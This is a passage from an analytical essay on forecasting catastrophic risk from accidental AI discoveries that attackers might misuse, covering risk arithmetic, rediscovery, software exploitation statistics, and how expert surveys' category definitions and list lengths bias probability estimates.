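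How well a measure works also depends on how many dangerous findings there are. Withholding one finding in five lowers D by about 18% when there are five findings, but by only about 8% when there are 50, because the group has many others to choose from. When there are many dangerous findings, a review of publications would have to catch nearly all of them to have much effect. Halving the chance that the group exists halves D whether there are five findings or 50.

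But *a* may not stay fixed while AI improves. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares a few powerful actors with many weak ones, who all have to complete the same chain of steps to release a biological agent. If the chain is long, a release is likely to come from a powerful actor. As the number of steps falls, the weak actors can quickly become the likelier source. A published finding may remove a step, so it could bring in attackers who had no chance of succeeding before.

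*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limitations, and that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. If that is right, AI could make attackers common by giving more people the capability. The claim is hard to test because people who can't make a weapon rarely get the chance to show whether they would use one.

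The danger grows fastest if the numbers of findings and possible attackers both increase. Suppose there are ten possible groups instead of one, each with a 5% chance of being willing and able to attack. With five published findings, the chance of at least one catastrophic attack is about 9%. With 50 findings, it is about 36%, nearly 40 times the original 0.9% for one group and five findings. Increasing only the findings tenfold raises the original chance less than fivefold, while increasing only the possible attackers tenfold raises it almost tenfold.

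Righetti (2025) used a more detailed model of attacks by one to five people in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* and found a similar interaction. When he raised either the ability or the willingness of people with science degrees to attack alone, expected deaths stayed below 33,000 a year. When he raised both, they exceeded 100,000.

His model also separates the effect of more attackers from the effect of new discoveries. He estimates that AI systems that coached users in laboratory work and planning would raise the number of people who could engineer viruses from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.05%. If AI also helped discover new viruses, that number of people would stay the same and the chance would rise only to 1.3%. But expected deaths would rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000, mainly because Righetti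 assumes that the epidemics would be deadlier.

These figures cover discovery in general, including deliberate searches, so they aren't estimates of route D. But they do show that catastrophes differ in severity, which the invented example ignores. Suppose catastrophes from accidental discoveries killed four times as many people as those on route M. In the original case, route D would then account for 59% of expected deaths but only 31% of the probability. A forecaster who misclassified route D would be much further off on deaths than on the number of attacks.

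### Findings that others would soon have made

The calculations so far give accidental discoveries credit for all of route D and leave out rediscovery.

Suppose other laboratories would have published three of the five findings almost at once. If the original laboratories withhold all five, D falls from 0.010 to 0.006 instead of to zero. More generally, if a share *r* of the danger would have arisen anyway, withholding the findings lowers D by (1 − r) × D. When *r* is 0.6, withholding them removes about 13% of the total risk instead of 31%.

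The longer rediscovery would take, the smaller the discount should be. If an attack is equally likely at any time in a five-year period, and another company would publish the insecticide compound after six months, about a tenth of the danger from that entry is due to the first company, so *r* is 0.9. If the other company would take four years, *r* is 0.2.

The discount changes only how much of the risk a particular laboratory could have prevented. The estimate of the total risk stays the same, because the five findings are public and the chance that somebody uses one is still 0.010. The discount also depends on who else would have made the same discovery. If other laboratories would also have found the compound by accident, a rule that applied to all of them could still prevent the whole 0.010. If an attacker would have found it by looking for weapons, then in estimating the risk in a world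 without the company's entry, the forecaster should move that part to route M.

When attackers are scarce and findings are common, the two effects reinforce each other. If the original laboratories withheld all 50 findings but other people published 30 of them anyway, D would fall only from 0.044 to 0.035. The laboratories could achieve more by finding remedies for the 50 than by keeping quiet.

Epidemiologists have a related problem with causes that only make a disease appear sooner. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen that causes asthma in people who would otherwise have developed it later. The usual formula estimates the excess fraction, which can miss such cases. Greenland and Robins distinguish this from the etiologic fraction, the share of cases to which the exposure contributed in any way. If a group uses the insecticide company's entry for an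 attack that it would otherwise have carried out a year later with somebody else's, the company has contributed to the attack, even though withholding the entry would only have delayed it by a year.

### Which inputs anyone has measured

Of the fields close to the example, only software has counts of both published dangers and attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives an idea of how the two grow together. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the Google report found that monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

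About one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 was exploited, which implies an average of roughly 7,600 disclosures a month. Hive Pro's count for 2025 averages about 4,000 a month. Disclosures therefore rose by about 90% and exploited flaws by about two-thirds, so exploitation grew slightly more slowly than disclosures. The comparison is rough because it combines two firms' counts. Sources also differ on the growth in attacks. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives averages of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 and 18 in 2026, an increase of about 70%, whereas *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the increase at almost 100%.

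The near-proportional growth in software is not good evidence that the routes simply add in biology, because software is the field where attackers are least likely to be scarce. AI may also have helped attackers while it produced more flaws. Google suggests that attackers could be using AI to turn published fixes and sample code into working attacks. If so, part of the increase comes from more capable attackers rather than from a larger choice of flaws.

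The example also assumes that an extra finding is as dangerous as the earlier ones. In software, flaws found by AI seem about as likely to be attacked as others. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026, of which attackers used 14, or 1.3%. But flaws found by AI may do more damage. Google found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code on somebody else's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes this difference largely to researchers pointing their AI agents at important systems, so the figures are weak evidence about what AI finds by accident.

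For attackers, there are estimates but few measurements. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses nine models of cyberattacks to estimate how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do. Anterola and colleagues describe the inputs to their cyber model as illustrative priors, and conclude that the evidence on biology is too thin to support any number. Reviewers of Righetti's model gave ranges that spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

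There is even less evidence for the inputs that distinguish route D from ordinary misuse. Nobody has counted dangerous accidental discoveries in biology or chemistry, or knows what share of them scientists publish. Some records of laboratory accidents exist, but the true rate is unknown, and a rate for ordinary pathogens might not apply to surprising new ones. Nobody seems to have measured how often other laboratories repeat dangerous discoveries, either. A company that rents one AI system to many laboratories could estimate part of this rate by counting how often the system flags the same compound for two customers who don't know about each other.

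## How category definitions change experts' estimates

Nobody has counted dangerous accidental discoveries in biology or chemistry, or the attacks that might follow from them, so forecasters have to ask experts for estimates. Those estimates depend on what the experts know, but also on how a survey defines its categories and how many it lists.

### Two estimates of about 21%

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

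The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy or privacy.

Two of the 24 risks are especially relevant here. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities, such as weapons development, that could lead to mass harm through malicious people, misaligned AI or a failure in the AI system. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to make weapons or malware, or to cause mass harm with them. The experts on average gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities and 21.0% from weapons and cyberattacks, assuming that companies and governments carry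 on as they are.

These categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. They did not ask how likely at least one of the catastrophes was, so a reader can only work out a range for that probability.

| How the two categories overlap | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe | 21.0% | 21.5% |
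| The two are independent | 4.5% | 38.0% |
| The two never coincide | 0% | 42.5% |

The highest total is almost twice the lowest, although the experts' answers are the same in every row. The 21-point difference is also larger than the study's 95% intervals for the two figures, which are about 10 and 12 points wide.

The definitions suggest that the truth is near the first row, because it is hard to imagine somebody causing a catastrophe with an AI-designed weapon unless the AI had a dangerous capability. But the estimates don't fit this reading very well. The same survey put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 17%, and "dangerous capabilities" also covers harm from misaligned AI. If that category included every catastrophe in the other two, and those two were independent of each other, its estimate should have been at least 34%.

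This may be partly because different people answered. Of the 272 experts, 120 said they knew about dangerous capabilities and 84 about weapons and cyberattacks. The experts may also have responded to their general impression of each category, without working out everything it included.

The study's account of its categories is not entirely consistent either. According to the supplement, the team chose the MIT scheme partly because its makers had designed the categories to be mutually exclusive, but according to a footnote in the main text, those makers did not treat them that way. Experts who assumed the categories were exclusive would have put bioweapons in only one of them, while the rest would have put them in both, and the averages don't show how many experts did each.

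The estimates for all 24 categories can't be added up to get an overall probability of catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of the categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the sum would be at least 180%. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they didn't assess the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

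### Cases that fit neither category

A large enough attack with the insecticide compound might count under both categories, one or neither. The attack is strictly speaking outside "weapons and cyberattacks" because the group used no AI. It may fit the other category, because malicious people did the harm and the screening system's ability to recognize extreme poisons is arguably a dangerous capability. But an expert who thought only large language models have dangerous capabilities would probably not have considered a small toxicity model.

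It is even easier to miss a case in which a virus escapes from a laboratory that was repeating a surprising AI-assisted result. Saeri and colleagues explain in their article that "dangerous capabilities" includes unintended failures, but the description that the experts saw mentioned only failures of the AI system. If the AI's result was correct and a technician let the virus out, no AI system failed, so an expert who followed the description closely would have left the case out.

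The definition of a catastrophe also affects the estimates. One anonymous expert wrote that losses from cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed $20 billion a year, which the expert took to be the catastrophic level. The survey's threshold was $100 billion, or $20 billion a year for five years, so the expert had apparently added up ordinary losses over the whole period. On that reading, a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks is almost certain even if nobody ever makes a bioweapon. A health minister who read the 21% as the chance of an attack that kills a million people would therefore be badly misled.

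Estimates tend to be much lower when the threshold is stricter. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, where the estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Some of this difference probably comes from who gave the estimates, since experts on a danger tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues.

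### Mistakes that cause harm directly

Definitions can affect non-numerical judgments in the same way. Shah and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, believe that severe harm from AI mistakes will be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They reason that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that it should work about as well for AI. They add that human mistakes seem to cause severe harm so rarely partly because they set such a high bar for what counts as severe.

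Their judgment may well be right about mistakes as they define them. But their definition covers only outputs that directly cause harm, which excludes accidental discoveries that someone later misuses, so their judgment isn't evidence about accidental discovery. A reader who took "mistakes" to mean everything that goes wrong by accident could easily conclude that accidental discovery hardly matters.

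The invented figures from the arithmetic example show how large the effect could be. In that example, accidents that nobody exploits have a probability of 0.002, a tenth of the 0.020 for attacks by people who seek out the knowledge themselves. If accidents also included attacks that use a published accidental discovery, their probability would be 0.012, or 60% of that for misuse. Calling accidents "significantly less likely" than misuse would then be a considerable exaggeration, even though only the definition had changed.

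The argument from safety engineering is also weaker for accidental discoveries. Testing is good at showing when a system does something its designers don't want, but the insecticide model did what they wanted. Shah and colleagues suggest four ways to reduce mistakes:

- making AI systems more capable
- keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes
- using "shields" that check whether an AI's actions are safe
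- deploying systems in stages

A more capable model would find more poisons. A shield might help, but only if someone had specified that releasing a list of rejected compounds could be unsafe. Keeping AI out of high-stakes situations would not have stopped the chemists, because people don't consider a search for insecticides high-stakes.

### When a car fails to start

Decades before the Delphi study, psychologists showed that the way a list is drawn up affects people's estimates. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used diagrams that grouped the reasons a car might fail to start into four to eight branches. In one experiment, a group of mechanics saw a tree with seven main branches, including ignition faults, fuel system faults, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 cases in which a car wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

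Another group of mechanics saw the same tree with three branches missing. They should have moved all the cases from those branches into "all other problems", but they moved too few, as did students who took part. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people thought a branch mattered more when it appeared as two branches.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, found that people who knew more about the domain were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't fully allow for what was missing. AI experts may be in a worse position than mechanics, who regularly see cars that won't start and find out why. No one has seen enough AI catastrophes to learn how often each cause is responsible.

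### Probabilities of descriptions

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation. In their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, when the alternative is A, is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

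where s is the support for each. "Death due to an accident" and "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describe the same event. But the longer description generally gets more support, because it reminds people of possibilities they might not have thought of. Psychologists call this unpacking.

Suppose an expert's support for "a catastrophic attack that AI made possible" is 2, and her support for "no such attack" is 18. She will put the chance of an attack at 2/20, or 10%. A survey then splits the attack into three kinds: a terrorist asks a chatbot for help, a state designs a weapon with AI, or somebody uses a published accidental discovery. If she gives each kind a support of 1, the total is 3 and her estimate rises to 3/21, or about 14%, although she has no new evidence.

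Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. If the survey mentioned that police might catch the attackers, the weapon might not work and a vaccine might stop the outbreak, her support for "no such attack" might rise from 18 to 27. She would then put the chance of an attack at 2/29, or about 7%. A survey that describes many ways for things to go wrong and none for them to go right is likely to produce higher estimates.

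This could also explain the odd figures in the Delphi study, where "dangerous capabilities" got a probability only half a point higher than "weapons and cyberattacks". The first category is broad and contains much of what the second describes in detail. If people's estimates depend on how a category is described, the small gap isn't surprising.

The theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that they sometimes add up to more and sometimes to less, and proposed an extended theory. Using the formula to correct a real survey would be risky, since nobody knows how much support an AI expert gives each description.

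### The pull toward equal shares

In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) identified another effect, which they call partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every event on a list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. The estimates end up too close to equal, so they depend on how many events the list contains.

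A simple version of this idea is

estimate = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × p

where *n* is the number of events on the list, *p* is what the person would believe without the list, and *w* is how strongly equal shares pull on the answer. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, which looks for ways to reduce the bias, starts from a model of the same general form.

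The Delphi study may be susceptible to this effect because its experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. An equal split would give "catastrophic" 20%, close to both 21.5% and 21.0%. If *w* were a quarter, an expert who believed the chance of catastrophe was 2% would report 6.5%, and one who believed a catastrophe was impossible would report 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that the average estimate was at least 5% for all 24 risks, even when the experts assumed that companies and governments would take pragmatic measures against them.

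But this could be a coincidence, since nobody has measured *w* for these experts and a quarter is an invented figure. If the experts had just divided the points evenly, every risk would have had an average severity of 3 on the five-point scale, but the two risks here scored 3.49. The tournament forecasters who gave probabilities well below 1% also show that people can resist the pull toward an even split, at least when the outcome is extreme enough.

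*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, supports partition dependence but finds that it varies more with context than expected. It therefore seems reasonable to expect some effect in a survey about AI, but not to predict its size.

### Adding accidental discovery to a survey

These experiments suggest how listing accidental discovery separately in a survey would affect estimates, though the effect would depend on the survey's format.

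Suppose first that a survey asks an expert to divide all AI catastrophes among their causes. She believes that 50% would come from deliberate misuse, including 5% in which the attacker uses an accidental discovery. She also believes that 35% would come from misaligned AI, 10% from malfunctions and 5% from anything else. If *w* is 0.3, the formula gives these answers:

| Cause | Her belief | Answer with four lines | Answer with five lines |
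|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of an accidental discovery | 5% | Included in the next line | 9.5% |
| Other deliberate misuse | 45% | 42.5%, for both kinds of misuse | 37.5% |
| Misaligned AI | 35% | 32% | 30.5% |
| Malfunction | 10% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Anything else | 5% | 11% | 9.5% |

In this example, listing misuse of an accidental discovery on its own line gives it almost twice the share that she believes it should have. But the two kinds of misuse then add up to 47%, which is closer to her real belief of 50% than the 42.5% on the shorter list.

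With the shorter list, the expert may not think of accidental discovery when she reads "deliberate misuse". The mechanics didn't allow enough for the causes missing from their tree, and she might do the same. Her estimate for misuse would then be too low, and her estimate for "anything else" wouldn't rise enough to make up for it.

In the Delphi study, by contrast, experts rated each risk separately. The estimates didn't have to add up to 100%, so a 25th risk would not have lowered the other 24. It would probably have received at least a few percent, as all the others did. If the experts had kept their old estimates for weapons and dangerous capabilities, anyone who added the new figure to them would have counted some attacks two or three times.

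A high estimate for a newly added category is therefore poor evidence that people had overlooked a large danger, as is a low estimate for misuse on a short list that accidental discovery is rare. The organizers could measure the list's effect by randomly giving half the experts the short list and the other half the long one. If the total for misuse differed between the groups by more than chance would explain, the difference in lists would be the cause.

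### Wording a better question

The simplest way to avoid omitting route D is to ask about a broad category, such as epidemics that people cause. This category includes both deliberate attacks and laboratory escapes, so nobody has to decide which of them an accidental discovery belongs with. But a government cannot tell from the answer whether to spend its money on laboratory safety or on stopping terrorists.

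A survey could keep the broad question and then divide the answer. It might ask:

1. What is the probability that, between 2027 and 2031, at least one event kills more than a million people and AI contributes to it?
2. Suppose that such an event happens, and consider only the first one. Out of 1,000 possible events of this kind, how many would belong in each of these groups?
   - Somebody meant to cause mass harm and used an accidental discovery.
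   - Somebody meant to cause mass harm and did not use an accidental discovery.
   - Nobody meant to cause mass harm, but an accidental discovery contributed.
   - Nobody meant to cause mass harm, and no accidental discovery contributed.

Each group is one combination of answers to two yes-or-no questions, so every event belongs in exactly one group. An attack that uses a published accidental discovery goes in the first group, and an attack by a terrorist who got a well-known recipe from a chatbot goes in the second. The escaped virus goes in the third. A misaligned AI causing a catastrophe by itself normally goes in the fourth, provided the survey explains that "somebody" means a human.

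Asking only about the first event prevents double counting when several catastrophes happen in the same period. If an expert answered 3% to the opening question and put 200 of the 1,000 events in the first group, her estimate for that group would be 0.6%. The question uses numbers of events because Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts judgments of frequency less than judgments of probability.

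The survey would also have to define "AI contributes". One of the Delphi experts asked whether harm meant "some notion of absolute harm" or a comparison with a world without AI. For a classification, it is easier to ask whether an attacker used a finding that an AI system helped produce, even if the attacker didn't know where it came from. The survey should ask separately whether the attack would have happened anyway, perhaps with another poison. If it combined the two questions, an expert who expected attackers to have plenty of alternatives would put almost nothing in the first group, and a reader might conclude that she expected nobody to use accidental discoveries.

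Experts also need to know what to assume about policy. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked about a future with "pragmatic mitigations". They deliberately kept the description short, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different measures. Estimates for accidental discovery would depend heavily on whether the experts assumed that journals check findings for danger before publishing them.

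Experts tend to give each group an equal share, even when the groups are well worded. An expert who had no idea how to divide 1,000 catastrophes among the four groups would put 250 in each, and so estimate that half involved an accidental discovery, because two of the groups do. The organizers could ask some experts to divide the catastrophes only by whether somebody meant to cause the harm, and compare their answers with the corresponding totals from the other experts. This would reveal some of the distortion, but not which estimates were more accurate.

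After a real catastrophe, investigators could count the deaths and might find out whether AI had contributed. But if the attackers had died or would not talk, investigators might never learn whether the idea came from a rejected insecticide.
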